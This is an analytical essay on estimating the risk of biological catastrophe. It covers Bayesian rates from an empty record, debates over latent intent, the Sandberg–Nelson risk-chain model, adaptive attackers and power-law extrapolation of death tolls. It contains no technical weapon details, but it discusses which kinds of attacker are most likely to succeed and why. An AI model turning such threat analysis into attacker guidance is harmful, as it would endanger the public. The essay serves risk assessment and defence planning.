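Nobody has killed 100 million people with a biological weapon. Dividing zero events by 80 years gives a rate of zero, which would mean that the event cannot happen. Statisticians avoid this by starting with weights on a range of possible rates, called a prior, and then reducing the weight on rates that fit the record badly. If the rate is λ, the chance of no events in T years is e^(−λT). At a rate of 10% a year, the chance of 80 years without an event is only 0.03%, so the record nearly rules that rate out. At 0.1% a year, the chance is 92%, so the record is only weak evidence against that rate.

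The answer depends on the prior. The Jeffreys prior, a standard choice when the analyst has no other information, gives each rate a starting weight proportional to 1/√λ. After n events in T years, the average of the remaining possibilities is

(n + ½) / T

With no events in 80 years, this is 0.5/80, or about 0.6% a year. Laplace's rule of succession instead treats every yearly probability between zero and one as equally likely at the start. It gives

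(n + 1) / (T + 2)

which is 1/82, or 1.2% a year. The first method in effect adds half an event to the record and the second adds a whole one.

An upper bound on the rate does not require a prior. The usual 95% bound is the annual rate λ at which a record of T years would have only a 5% chance of containing no events. Solving e^(−λT) = 0.05 gives λ ≈ 3/T, or about 3.8% a year for an 80-year record. A true rate of 3% a year would be somewhat surprising but would not conflict with the evidence.

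The table shows how these figures change with the start of the record.

| Record starts after | Years without an event | Jeffreys | Laplace | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 126 | 0.4% | 0.8% | 2.4% |
| 1946, the first full year after the Second World War | 80 | 0.6% | 1.2% | 3.8% |
| 1972, the treaty banning biological weapons | 54 | 0.9% | 1.8% | 5.6% |
| 2001, the anthrax letters | 25 | 2.0% | 3.7% | 12% |

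Moving the start from 1946 to 2001 more than triples the estimate, even though no catastrophe occurred in either period, because a shorter period without a catastrophe is weaker evidence that catastrophes are rare. One argument for starting late is that the biology of 1950 has little bearing on what an attacker could do now. But the later the start, the more the estimate reflects the half or whole event that the formula added.

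People with other information may reasonably start with a much lower prior. Millett and Snyder-Beattie report an informal survey at a 2008 Oxford conference in which the median participant gave a 2% chance that an engineered pandemic would cause human extinction by 2100. That is about 0.02% a year, roughly a thirtieth of the Jeffreys figure for an 80-year record. Much of the gap arises because the survey asked about extinction rather than 100 million deaths.

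The reference class can also change the unit of the rate. For states, no catastrophes in 280 program-years gives a Jeffreys estimate of 0.18% per program per year. If five programs existed today, the total would be 0.9% a year. For individuals, the estimate depends on how many people were capable of ending civilization. If all 180,000 of the scientists that Sotos counted had been capable since 2015, there would have been about two million person-years without anyone doing so, and the Jeffreys estimate would be one in four million per person per year. If only 11,000 were capable, the low end of the range implied by Sharkey's filter, it would be about one in 240,000.

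Multiplying each rate by its own number of people gives the same total, 4.5% a year, because the number of people cancels out. But if another 10,000 people became capable, the annual risk would rise by 0.25 percentage points under the first estimate and by about four under the second. A forecaster who expects a technology to spread therefore needs to know how many people had it during the quiet years.

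All these estimates describe completed catastrophes, so they depend on whether actors succeeded and how severe the harm was, as well as on intent. A record with no catastrophes could mean that nobody wanted to cause one, or that many people did and none could. The record is even less informative about extinction because, as Kallenborn and Ackerman point out, nobody would be alive to study a successful case, so every historian will find zero extinctions whatever the true risk was.

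### Does the record understate how many people would try?

*Latent intent* is the willingness to cause a catastrophe among people who have not tried because they do not think they could succeed. Snyder-Beattie thinks there is a lot of it. On this view, bioterrorism has been rare and mostly ineffective because the technology was out of reach, and many people and groups would be motivated to cause a catastrophe if the technology became widely available.

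The disagreement is over f, the share of willing actors who think the weapon is within reach and therefore try. If attempts have occurred at a rate r, they would occur at a rate of r/f if everyone willing had access. The historical rate of 2.5% a year, from R.I.S.E. and Aum, is consistent with either a high or a low f. If half of all willing groups tried, f is 0.5 and wide access would produce one attempt every 20 years. If only one in 100 tried, wide access would produce 2.5 attempts a year.

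Carus gives Snyder-Beattie some support, finding abundant evidence that some people wanted to inflict mass casualties with biological agents but lacked the capability. Kallenborn and Ackerman likewise conclude that the ambitions of such groups have vastly exceeded their abilities. But these are only the people who appear in the record, and we cannot tell from their failures how many others wanted to cause mass casualties but never tried.

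Past terrorists may also be the wrong people to study. Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting engineered pandemics, argues in *Out-of-distribution Bioattacks* (2023) that the most dangerous future attackers may be people who sincerely believe the world would be better without humans, perhaps because they care about animals or want to end suffering. He expects such people to reject smaller attacks, which would cause suffering without bringing them closer to their goal. However many of them there were, they would therefore not appear in a list of past attacks until one of them thought killing everyone was feasible.

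The history of R.I.S.E. is evidence against part of this argument. Its founders held nearly the same beliefs that worry Kaufman, and they scaled their plan down to a regional attack when the original proved too ambitious. Aum also carried out smaller attacks. If other groups behaved like these two, people who want to kill most of humanity would leave some trace in the record before they were capable of doing it. But two cases cannot show that everyone would behave this way, especially since researchers would miss a group that waited in secret.

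Kaufman does not think these views are common, but the number of people who hold them matters less than how many of those people have the relevant skills. Suppose one person in 100 million, or 80 people worldwide, would kill everyone if they could. If this wish were unrelated to scientific ability, the chance that Sotos's 180,000 scientists included at least one such person would be about one in 550. If the wish were 100 times as common among scientists as among others, the chance would be about one in six. Kaufman suspects a link of this kind, arguing that such views are disproportionately common among serious, engineering-minded people who trust moral arguments. No survey has measured whether willingness to kill is linked to scientific ability.

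Skeptics expect most violent people to choose simpler weapons even when biological ones are available. Mauroni's *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech* gives the example of an angry loner who wants to kill strangers and can buy a semi-automatic rifle at a gun show. Mauroni argues that states have little use for novel agents either, since familiar ones would serve them well and might be harder to trace. Mauroni also challenges those who worry about terrorist groups with catastrophic aims to "Name one" that exists today.

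Terrorists' past choices of weapon are consistent with this. *The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack* (Turner, Marinconz and Shimp, 2025) puts bioterrorism at 0.02% of all terrorist attacks. Biological weapons are also used less often than chemical ones. The database that Tin and colleagues used for their count has 434 chemical events and 123 biological ones. Aum had more success with nerve gas than with pathogens. But Snyder-Beattie would also expect people to avoid a weapon that rarely works, so these figures cannot show whether terrorists would still avoid a cheap and reliable one.

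Mauroni's argument is strongest for people who want to kill a particular group or make a political point, since a gun or a bomb can do either. It is weaker for someone who wants to kill everyone, which a gun can't do. So the skeptics may be right about nearly all violent people, while Snyder-Beattie is right about the few who matter to a model of catastrophe. The intent rate would then be very low but above zero, which is enough to matter in Sotos's model.

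### Evidence that could narrow the disagreement

The most direct evidence would come from people who already have access to a dangerous weapon. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* recounts that investigators concluded an American biodefense researcher had sent the 2001 anthrax letters, using material stolen from work. Carus describes another insider, the Japanese physician Mitsuru Suzuki, who allegedly infected colleagues and patients out of anger at how the hospital had treated him. Dividing the number of such cases by the number of people with access would give an intent rate without anyone having to guess f.

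Suppose 10,000 people had access to such material for 50 years and one of them used it to kill. The rate would be one in 500,000 per person per year. The rate for a catastrophe would be lower, because neither insider tried to kill millions of people. But employers screen people who handle dangerous pathogens, so the rate might be higher in a less thoroughly screened population.

Studying abandoned plans would also help. Police files, trial records and interviews with former members could show how many violent groups considered biological weapons and why they gave up. The findings would support Snyder-Beattie's view if most of them dropped the idea because it was too hard, and Mauroni's if they had the skills but still preferred bombs. Such a study would have to look beyond databases of biological incidents, which mostly omit people who briefly considered the idea and chose something else.

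Researchers could also track serious attempts as the technology gets easier to use. If lack of means is the main obstacle, each fall in cost or difficulty should bring more attempts to acquire biological agents, whereas skeptics would expect little change. The count should include only people who obtained an agent or made a real effort to, because the large increase in hoaxes during the 1990s isn't evidence for either view. A flat trend would not refute Kaufman, who expects the most dangerous people to hold back until extinction looks achievable, so this part of Kaufman's argument is hard to test before it is too late.

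Surveys could measure how many people think human extinction would be good, but most people who hold that view may have no wish to kill anyone. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, founded in 1991, wants humanity to disappear through voluntary population control. Counting everyone who shares this goal as a potential attacker would greatly overestimate the intent rate. The rate depends on how many of them would use force, and anyone willing to do so has good reason not to tell a pollster.

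### How the risk divides among states, terrorists and accidents

Snyder-Beattie has roughly estimated the sources of risk for biological catastrophes that would kill a substantial fraction of humanity. The estimate leaves out AI systems acting on their own.

| Source of risk | Best guess | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorists and other non-state actors | 80% | 65–95% |
| State weapons programs | 15% | 5–25% |
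| Accidents by well-intentioned scientists | 5% | 1–10% |

Snyder-Beattie warns against taking these numbers too literally and says they rest on rules of thumb. The numbers also reverse the historical pattern, in which states ran the largest programs and caused most of the deaths. The reversal follows from the belief in latent intent. If many people would use a catastrophic weapon and technology is bringing one within their reach, past attacks are weak evidence about future ones.

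Snyder-Beattie attributes more than 80% of the state share to accidents and unauthorized releases from weapons programs, so most of that share does not depend on intent to cause a catastrophe. This leaves less than 3% of the total for a government's deliberate use of a catastrophic weapon. A government would risk killing its own people with such a weapon, and Snyder-Beattie compares the chance of deliberate use to the chance of an intentional nuclear attack. The two might well happen together, which Snyder-Beattie regards as the best argument for giving deliberate state use more weight.

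The split of risk among the three sources is very sensitive to the intent rate for terrorists. If the skeptics are right and the risk from terrorists is a tenth of what Snyder-Beattie believes, while the other two risks stay the same, states would account for about 54% of the remaining risk, terrorists for 29% and scientific accidents for 18%. The total would fall by 72%, and a funder would have more reason to spend the next dollar on preventing leaks from state programs than on stopping terrorists from buying DNA.

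## From intent to success: many weak actors or a few strong ones

Someone who wants to kill millions of people may not be able to do it. Individuals vastly outnumber governments, but a government can hire hundreds of specialists, while most individuals can hire none. Whether the many weak actors or the few strong ones pose more of the risk depends on how quickly the chance of success rises with an actor's resources.

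The Oxford researchers Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson built a simple model of this trade-off in *Who Should We Fear More* (2020). They wrote it for biological attacks, but nothing in the mathematics is specific to biology.

### The risk chain

In the model, an attack is a chain of N steps, from forming the intention to releasing the weapon, and an actor must pass every one. Each actor has some level of *power*, roughly meaning money, skill, staff and equipment. The chance of passing a step rises with power along an S-shaped curve. It is close to zero for very weak actors, climbs steeply in the middle and levels off near one for the strongest. Power follows a power law across actors, so with each tenfold increase in power, actors become rarer by a constant factor.

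Let n(x) be the number of actors whose power is close to x, and s(x) their chance of passing a step. If the steps are independent and everyone makes one attempt, the expected number of successes at that level of power is

R(x) = n(x) · s(x)^N

In this formula, risk is proportional to the number of actors and to the Nth power of their chance of passing each step. In a six-step chain, halving the number of actors halves the risk, while halving their chance at each step divides it by 64. This is why Sandberg and Nelson find that, if an attack occurs, "the expected perpetrator would likely be highly powered", even though weaker actors are far more numerous. They also find that weaker actors quickly become the more likely perpetrators as the number of necessary steps falls.

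A specific pair of curves shows where the danger peaks. Measure power in units of the level at which an actor has even odds of passing a step, and let s(x) = x/(1 + x), which is S-shaped when plotted against the logarithm of power. Suppose also that each tenfold band of power contains 10^a times fewer actors than the band below it. The risk is then greatest at

x = N/a − 1

If a = 1, the actors who pose the most risk in a six-step chain have five times the even-odds level of power and pass each step 83% of the time. In a two-step chain, they have exactly the even-odds level. With only one step, the weakest actors pose the most risk. A steeper power law also shifts risk toward weaker actors. If a = 2, the actors who pose the most risk in a six-step chain have only twice the even-odds level. Sandberg and Nelson's result therefore depends on how quickly the number of actors falls as power rises,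 as well as on the length of the chain.

### Individuals, groups and states

Suppose a million individuals, a thousand groups and ten states each make one attempt. An individual has a 0.1 chance of passing each step, a group 0.5 and a state 0.9. These numbers are invented to illustrate how the balance between weak and strong actors shifts with the number of steps. The table gives the expected number of successes.

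| Steps in the chain | Individuals | Groups | States |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 | 250 | 8.1 |
| 4 | 100 | 63 | 6.6 |
| 6 | 1 | 16 | 5.3 |
| 8 | 0.01 | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| 10 | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 3.5 |

Success is most likely to come from individuals if the chain has four steps or fewer, from groups if it has five to seven, and from states if it has eight or more. At six steps, groups account for 71% of the expected successes and individuals for about 5%.

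Weak actors can also overtake strong ones when the chain stays the same length. If individuals' chance of passing each step rises from 0.1 to 0.3, their total successes over six steps rise from 1 to about 730, which is 35 times as many as groups and states combined. Improving only one step does much less. Raising the chance to 0.3 at that step would triple the individuals' total, and making the step certain would multiply it by ten. To judge whether a new technology empowers weak actors, an analyst should therefore consider how many steps it makes easier, as well as how much it helps with the most striking one.

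The example also assumes that everyone tries equally often, which is unrealistic. Multiplying each total by that kind of actor's intent rate allows for differences in motive. If states tried a hundredth as often as individuals, perhaps because they feared retaliation or infecting their own people, their six-step total would fall from 5.3 to 0.05, well below the individuals' total. So states could be by far the most able actors even if their deliberate use makes up less than 3% of the risk, as Snyder-Beattie estimates.

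The million individuals in this model's example are people who might try, and most of them would fail for lack of skill. A capable actor, by definition, can carry out every step. If a modeler starts from a count that already excludes unskilled people, as Sharkey's filter did, the success rate should cover only other causes of failure, such as bad luck and the police, so that lack of skill isn't counted twice.

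### When the steps are not independent

Raising a single probability to the Nth power treats all individuals as equally able, but someone who is good at one technical step is more likely to be good at the next. Suppose one individual in 100 passes each step half the time, and the others are slightly worse than before, so that the average chance is still 0.1. The 10,000 able individuals would then produce about 156 successes in a six-step chain, and the other 990,000 would produce fewer than one. The total rises from 1 to 157 with no change in average ability, and individuals now produce more successes than groups. A study of how typical novices perform at each step could therefore badly underestimate the risk, because nearly all of it comes from unusually able people.

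Retries have a similar effect. If a failed try had no consequences and an individual could make five tries at each step, the chance of passing a step would rise from 10% to 41%, and a million individuals would produce about 4,700 successes. With the same five tries, the thousand groups would go from 16 successes to about 830. Weak actors gain more because they fail more often. In practice, failures use up money and time, and each one gives somebody another chance to notice.

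Larger teams are also more likely to be noticed. More members bring more skills, but any of them might talk, defect or turn out to be an informer. If each member has an independent 2% chance of exposing the plot, a group of 50 stays secret 36% of the time and a group of 200 less than 2% of the time. Groups of 50 in the six-step example would then produce about six successes instead of 16, and groups of 200 would produce about 0.3. Discovery isn't certain for a large group, though, as Aum Shinrikyo's repeated attacks show.

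Governments have little to fear from their own police, but secrecy can still damage their weapons programs. Eukaryote Writes Blog reviews a book by Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on why the American, Soviet, Iraqi, South African and Aum bioweapons programs produced so little of military value despite enormous spending. Part of the explanation is that secrecy forces senior managers to take more of their subordinates' results on trust, so a mistake at one step can go unnoticed until it ruins a later one. If this account is right, a 0.9 chance of passing each step is too high for states. At 0.7, the ten states would average 1.2 successes in a six-step chain instead of 5.3.

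### What if one step is much harder than the rest?

Sandberg and Nelson also considered chains whose steps differ in difficulty, and found that the hardest step is the main limit on who succeeds. In 2023, Michael Montague of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security built a threat model around such a step. *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology* argues that testing whether a newly designed organism would spread in the outside world is vastly harder than any earlier step. Montague reasons that spread depends mostly on the environment, so a developer cannot predict it from the design and would have to repeat slow, expensive tests after every change. In Montague's view, better laboratory tools or AI would not remove this obstacle, because developers would still lack the necessary data about the world.

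By this argument, lone attackers and very small organizations cannot afford to develop such an agent, and nobody could develop one by accident, because it must be deliberately and repeatedly redesigned. States could afford it but have easier ways to make war. Montague concludes that the most likely threat is an ideologically motivated group, large enough to pay for the testing and small enough to escape notice, and gives Aum Shinrikyo and the Rajneeshees as the nearest historical examples.

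Montague presents this as a correction of Sandberg and Nelson, who, in Montague's account, argued that weak actors as a class "represent the bulk of the danger of misuse of biotechnology". But according to the abstract of *Who Should We Fear More*, the likely perpetrator is highly powered, and weak actors overtake strong ones only as the number of steps falls. Montague's description therefore fits only short chains. The two papers are closer than Montague suggests, because one very hard step is also a reason to expect a strong perpetrator in Sandberg and Nelson's model. Their main disagreement is about the future, since Sandberg and Nelson's model allows for technology shortening the chain until weak actors dominate, while Montague thinks the hard step will prevent this.

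But a hard step favors strong actors only if, going from strong actors to weak ones, the chance of passing it falls faster than the number of actors who reach it rises. In the two-step chain above, individuals produce 10,000 successes, groups 250 and states about eight. If groups passed a third step once in 1,000 tries and states once in ten, groups would produce 0.25 successes and states 0.8. Individuals would produce only 0.001 if they passed it once in ten million tries. If they passed it once in 10,000 tries, they would produce one success and still be the likeliest source.

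Montague estimates that the hard step is tens of thousands to tens of millions of times harder than earlier ones. Difficulty is not the same as probability of failure, but a range that wide could cover both outcomes in the example. The range comes from theoretical argument, not measurement, and Montague offers the model as a guide for when empirical data are lacking.

Weak actors might also get past a hard step because somebody else has already done the work. Montague treats the developer of a weapon as the relevant actor, since whoever releases it is only as dangerous as their supplier. But if a well-funded organization lost, sold or published what it had learned, many weaker actors could skip the step that had kept them out. Esvelt warns, for example, that one piece of published knowledge could empower thousands of skilled people. Montague would reply that a weapon defenders already understand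 is much less dangerous than a new one. That may make such an attack less severe, but weak actors could still skip the hard step.

The disagreement affects which defenses are worth funding. Montague wants governments to put less emphasis on controlling access to biotechnology, including by screening synthetic DNA orders, because any organization with the resources for the hard step could also get around the controls. Montague wants intelligence agencies to look instead for the large footprint such a program would leave. Snyder-Beattie expects most of the risk to come from poorly resourced actors, and *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* gives priority to DNA screening and safeguards on AI models. Both favor more intelligence work, so that is the safer investment while the question remains open.

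Montague intends the model to hold for any biological agent, which makes it threat-agnostic within biology. But the argument relies on how living things spread, so it gives no reason to expect an equally hard step in other technologies.

### Attackers who respond to defenses

All of these calculations hold an actor's chance of success at each step fixed. But attackers can change their plans when defenders make a step harder, which is why Sandberg and Nelson want steps that are hard to bypass as well as hard to complete. Suppose an attacker's best route succeeds 1.6% of the time and the next best 1.2%. A defense that halves the best route's success rate reduces the risk by only a quarter, rather than half, if the attacker notices and switches routes.

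American officials have argued about this problem since the Department of Homeland Security made its first national assessment of bioterrorism risk in 2006. The department used probabilistic risk assessment, which engineers developed for problems such as reactor accidents. This method breaks an event into a sequence of stages and gives each possible outcome a probability. The National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), written by a committee of outside experts, found mathematical mistakes that had corrupted the results and more basic problems with how the assessment represented terrorists.

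The closing chapter of the National Academies' *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* addresses basic problems in the department's assessment, which had treated terrorists' decisions as random events with probabilities that did not depend on how much damage each option would do. The report recommends modeling these decisions as choices. In one proposed model, the defender first invests in protection that the attacker can see, the attacker then picks whatever would do the most damage, and the defender limits the harm with the resources already in place. The probability of each attack is then calculated, so experts no longer have to guess it.

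This approach has its own weakness, because it assumes that attackers choose well. Aum kept trying to use pathogens despite repeated failures, which is hard to reconcile with the assumption that a group always picks its most damaging option. The National Academies committee described its proposal as very conservative, since it prepares the defender for the worst possible attack. That can be sensible for planning defenses, but using it to estimate an annual rate would tend to overstate the expected harm.

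Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, defend the older method. They accept that terrorists adapt, so they propose estimating probabilities for current defenses and updating them whenever a new one is added. They also point out that governments will make judgments about attacks anyway, and that numbers are clearer than words. For example, in 1951 American intelligence analysts described a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia as a "serious possibility". When one of them, Sherman Kent, asked colleagues what odds they had meant, the answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

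A year later, Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, argued that updating the estimates is not enough, because attackers may know things that defenders do not. (Gerald Brown had helped write the committee's proposal about visible defenses, so the two critiques are not independent.) In one example, an attacker chooses between plan A, which has a 30% chance of success, and plan B, which has a 60% chance. An undefended success would kill a million people. Plan B looks better, and spending the whole defense budget on stopping it would save an expected 540,000 lives. But if the attacker can find out in advance whether plan B will work, and will switch to plan A if it won't, splitting the budget between the two plans would save 576,000.

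Another of their examples is directly relevant to comparing weak and strong actors. It gives hypothetical figures for how many attacks of two types succeeded.

| Attackers | Type A successes | Type B successes |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Type B attacks succeed about twice as often as type A attacks for both elite and ordinary attackers. Type A's success rate in the bottom row is about four times as high as type B's only because elite attackers nearly always chose type A. A defender who saw only that row would defend against type A. If the new defenses pushed everyone toward type B, the success rate would roughly double for both kinds of attacker.

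Brown and Cox also show that an attacker's success rate depends on patience. Someone who waits until success is likely will attack rarely and usually succeed. A historical record full of impatient attackers, who try more often and fail more, would therefore be a poor guide to the success rate of the patient idealists who worry Kaufman.

Ezell replied that intelligence analysts already take terrorists' knowledge into account. In their rejoinder, *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011), Brown and Cox answered that nobody can take account of knowledge they don't have. They also disputed Ezell's use of a military crisis-forecasting program as evidence that prediction works. An evaluation of that program had found that simple models could nearly meet its accuracy targets largely by projecting the recent past forward, although such models miss every new conflict. Base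 rates can mislead in the same way. A forecaster who had predicted "no biological catastrophe" every year since 1946 would have been right every time without giving any information about when one might come.

A threat-agnostic model avoids some of these problems because it does not rank weapons. If an attacker switches from one pathogen to another, or to a chemical, the number of actors and their intent stay the same, and a historical success rate already reflects switching by past attackers. The model is more prone to error when it pools actors of very different ability into a single success rate, as in the bottom row of the table. Using separate rates for individuals, groups and states reduces that error, but the few recorded cases must then be divided among three estimates.

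Adaptation matters most when a funder uses the model to decide which step to make harder. The approach is still used, for instance in Righetti's model of AI assistance. For such models, Ezell and colleagues suggest that analysts show the revised estimate beside the original one, since defenders can rarely tell whether attackers have noticed a new defense. For the attacker with two routes, analysts would report a 1.6% chance of success before the defense, and afterward 0.8% if the attacker does not notice it and 1.2% if the attacker does.

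## Extrapolating from the death tolls of past attacks and wars

A successful attack may kill only a few people. The attacks of September 11, 2001 killed nearly 3,000, more than any other terrorist attack in modern history. In these models, a catastrophe kills at least 100 million. To estimate how often an attack would be that severe, modelers measure how quickly attacks become rarer as death tolls rise, and assume the pattern continues far beyond the worst attack on record.

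Death tolls from attacks and wars usually follow a power law, in which events become rarer by the same factor with each tenfold increase in deaths. The English physicist Lewis Fry Richardson found this pattern in the 1940s in conflicts from 1820 to 1945. *Modeling the Self-Organized Criticality of War Size* (Cederman 2001) gives his counts: 188 conflicts killed about 1,000 people, 63 about 10,000, 24 about 100,000, five about a million, and two, the world wars, about ten million. On average, conflicts became about three times rarer with each tenfold increase in deaths.

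If the smallest event kills one person, the chance that an event kills more than x people is

P(X > x) = x^(−k)

The number k is the slope. At k = 0.5, a death toll ten times as large is about 3.2 times rarer, and at k = 1 it is ten times rarer. (Many papers report a different exponent, α, which equals k + 1.)

Very large events are far more common under a power law than under a bell curve. *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (Clauset, Young and Gleditsch, 2007) illustrates this with the 600 largest American cities, whose average population was about 166,000 in 2000. If city sizes followed a bell curve with the same average and spread, the largest would have about 780,000 people, but New York had 8 million. A power law with k = 1.36 fits the cities well and predicts a largest city of about 5.5 million.

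A modeler can therefore measure the slope from small events, which are common, and extend the line to estimate huge ones. *The developmental dynamics of terrorist organizations* (2009) compares this to how seismologists study large earthquakes through small ones. The earthquake method works because the same physical process produces both. Extrapolating from attacks and wars also requires that small and large events come from the same process, but this is harder to check.

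### Millett and Snyder-Beattie's calculation

Millett and Snyder-Beattie used power laws to estimate the yearly risk of human extinction from biological weapons, with separate estimates for terrorism and war. They took the slope of the power law for terrorism from past attacks with chemical or biological weapons, and the slope for war from 97 wars between 1820 and 1997.

| Step | Terrorism | War |
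|---|---|---|
| Slope k | 0.5 | 0.41 |
| Chance that one event kills more than 5 billion people | 0.000014 | 0.0001 |
| Events per year | 1 | 0.5 |
| Share of such events in which biological weapons cause the deaths | All | 10% |
| Chance that extinction follows | 10% | 10% |
| Annual risk of extinction | 1.4 in a million | 5 in 10 million |

The second row is 5 billion raised to the power −k. For terrorism, this is one divided by the square root of 5 billion, or about one in 71,000. Multiplying down the column gives the annual risk.

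The result is extremely sensitive to the slope, because the calculation applies it across almost ten orders of magnitude. The next table shows the terrorism results for other slopes, with everything else unchanged.

| Slope k | One attack in this many kills over 100 million | One attack in this many kills over 5 billion | Annual risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 250 | 810 | 1 in 8,100 |
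| 0.4 | 1,600 | 7,600 | 1 in 76,000 |
| 0.5 | 10,000 | 71,000 | 1 in 710,000 |
| 0.6 | 63,000 | 660,000 | 1 in 6.6 million |
| 0.7 | 400,000 | 6.2 million | 1 in 62 million |

Changing the slope by 0.1 changes the extinction risk by a factor of about nine. The slope of 0.5 comes from only 19 attacks, and Clauset and colleagues give it a standard error of 0.2. All the slopes in the table lie within one standard error of their estimate, yet the risk in the top row is about 7,600 times the risk in the bottom row.

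Several other inputs are guesses. Nobody has data on how often extinction would follow 5 billion deaths, so the 10% in both columns is a judgment. The 10% share of the worst wars in which biological weapons would do the killing is also a judgment, although Millett and Snyder-Beattie point out that great powers used or developed such weapons in both world wars and the Cold War. The calculation also assumes that wars will start as often as they did between 1820 and 1997.

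The rate of one terrorist attack a year comes from Gryphon Scientific's count, which includes hoaxes, whereas the slope describes only attacks with casualties. The data contain 19 of these over about 38 years, or one every two years, and using that rate would halve the risk. Millett and Snyder-Beattie also use the slope to predict deaths, although it describes deaths and injuries combined. The largest of the 19 attacks, Aum Shinrikyo's nerve gas attack in Tokyo, appears in the data with 5,012 casualties. Nearly all of these were injuries, and Clauset and colleagues warn that the total is too high.

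A correction to the war estimate would raise it instead. The formula assumes that the smallest event kills one person, but the database used to estimate the slope for wars leaves out those that killed fewer than 1,000 combatants. If the power law starts at 1,000 deaths, the chance that a war kills more than 5 billion people is 17 times higher. The annual risk then rises from 5 in 10 million to about 9 in a million, which is higher than the estimate for terrorism.

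Millett and Snyder-Beattie call the method naive and offer its results only as rough orders of magnitude. The terrorism estimate is not even that precise, given the standard error of the slope.

### How well do power laws fit the record?

The evidence for a power law is much stronger for terrorism as a whole than for chemical and biological attacks. Clauset and colleagues analyzed 9,101 attacks since 1968 that killed at least one person. Above 12 deaths, a power law with a slope of 1.38 fitted the data well. Power laws also fitted when they separated the attacks by weapon type or by the wealth of the target country, although the slopes differed.

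With a slope of 1.38, each tenfold increase in deaths makes an attack 24 times rarer, so huge attacks are far less likely than with a slope of 0.5. The database has about 14 attacks a year with at least 12 deaths. Extending the power law to 5 billion deaths, and keeping the 10% chance of extinction, gives an annual extinction risk of about 2 in a trillion. That is nearly a million times lower than Millett and Snyder-Beattie's estimate, almost entirely because it uses a different reference class. The full set of terrorist attacks provides far more data than the 19 chemical and biological attacks, but it is less similar to the event in question because nearly all of those attacks involved guns or bombs.

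The slope also determines whether rare disasters or ordinary attacks cause most of the expected deaths. At a slope of 0.5, attacks that kill ten times as many people are only about three times rarer, so larger attacks add more expected deaths. Millett and Snyder-Beattie conclude from this that governments may save more lives by concentrating on the worst attacks. That conclusion doesn't follow at a slope of 1.38, where each tenfold increase in size adds less than half as many expected deaths as the one before.

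In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2013) tested whether September 11 was an outlier among terrorist attacks. They removed it from a database of 13,274 deadly attacks between 1968 and 2007, drew many random samples from the remaining attacks, and fitted a curve to the largest attacks in each sample. Depending on the type of curve, they estimated an 11% to 35% chance of at least one attack as deadly as September 11 over those 40 years. An attack of that size was therefore fairly unlikely but not an outlier.

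Forecasts were less precise. *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2013), a comment published with the paper, notes that the paper's estimates of the chance of another such attack between 2012 and 2021 ranged from 4% to 94%, depending on the curve and on how many attacks the forecaster expected. In a separate comment, White (2013) objected to predicting rare events from long historical trends alone. According to the journal's *Editorial* (Paddock, 2013), discussants also questioned the method's assumption that attacks are independent draws from one unchanging distribution.

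In *Only the Dead*, the political scientist Bear Braumoeller fitted a power law to the death tolls of past wars. Vasco Grilo's *Can a war cause human extinction?* quotes his estimates that a given war has a 1 in 200 chance of being at least twice as deadly as the Second World War, and a 3 in 10,000 chance of killing at least 8 billion combatants, which would mean extinction. At a rate of one new war every two years, the chance of an extinction-level war is about 0.015% a year. The researcher Stephen Clare used Braumoeller's figures to put the chance of such a war this century at about 1%.

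Other curves fit the same records about as well as a power law. Clauset and Woodard compared the power law for terrorism with a log-normal distribution, whose tail resembles a power law over a limited range and then drops faster, and could not tell which fit better. González-Val (2015), in *War size distribution*, found only moderate support for a power law in war deaths and could not reject the log-normal either. The choice of curve makes little difference to the estimated probability of an attack twice as large as any before it, but a very large difference to the estimated probability of extinction, because the curves diverge at death tolls far beyond any on record.

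### Much lower estimates from other curves

Grilo argues that power laws greatly overestimate the risk of extinction. A power law has no upper limit, so it gives some probability to a war that kills 80 billion people, ten times the number alive today. The real probability must fall faster than a power law at some point, and Grilo thinks the data for the deadliest years already show this.

To test this, Grilo used yearly war deaths as a share of the world's population from 1816 to 2014, and fitted 111 types of distribution to the deadliest tenth of the years (about 20). If combatants make up half of all war deaths, the median of the 100 best fits is an annual extinction risk of about 6 in 100 trillion, or one extinction-level war about every 16 trillion years. A power law fitted to the same years gave an annual risk of 0.0122%, almost the same as Clare's estimate and about 2 billion times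 higher than Grilo's median.

The *generalized Pareto distribution*, a family of curves that statisticians often use for extreme events, gave a risk of exactly zero. Its formula is

P(X > x) = (1 + ξ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ)

where u is the size at which the tail begins and σ sets its scale. The number ξ controls the shape. If ξ is positive, the far end of the curve behaves like a power law with a slope of 1/ξ. If ξ is negative, the curve reaches zero at u + σ/|ξ|, and anything larger is impossible. Grilo's fit had a negative ξ, so it ruled out extinction on the basis of about 20 years in which war never killed even 1% of humanity.

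Grilo prefers the generalized Pareto family to a power law because of a theorem that the extreme tail of most distributions approaches a generalized Pareto. Aaron Clauset, whom Grilo consulted, replied that the theorem holds only in the limit of infinitely many wars, and nobody knows how close the record of past wars is to that limit. Grilo also concedes that the theorem applies to death tolls themselves, whereas the analysis used their logarithms.

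Clauset also objected to the reading of the data, and said that calculations of extinction risk like Grilo's "are fun, but they are not science". He argued that even when events follow a power law, chance often makes the plotted curve appear to bend downward at the few largest events. He also argued that a close fit by Grilo's measure does not show that a curve is right for this kind of data. Grilo's results support this second objection, because 102 of the fits looked almost perfect, yet their estimates of annual extinction risk ranged from zero to 15.7%.

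A later analysis, Grilo's *Can a conflict cause human extinction?*, used a longer record, covering 1400 to 2000 and including civilian deaths. It again favored a very low risk, but it reversed the ranking of the two kinds of curve.

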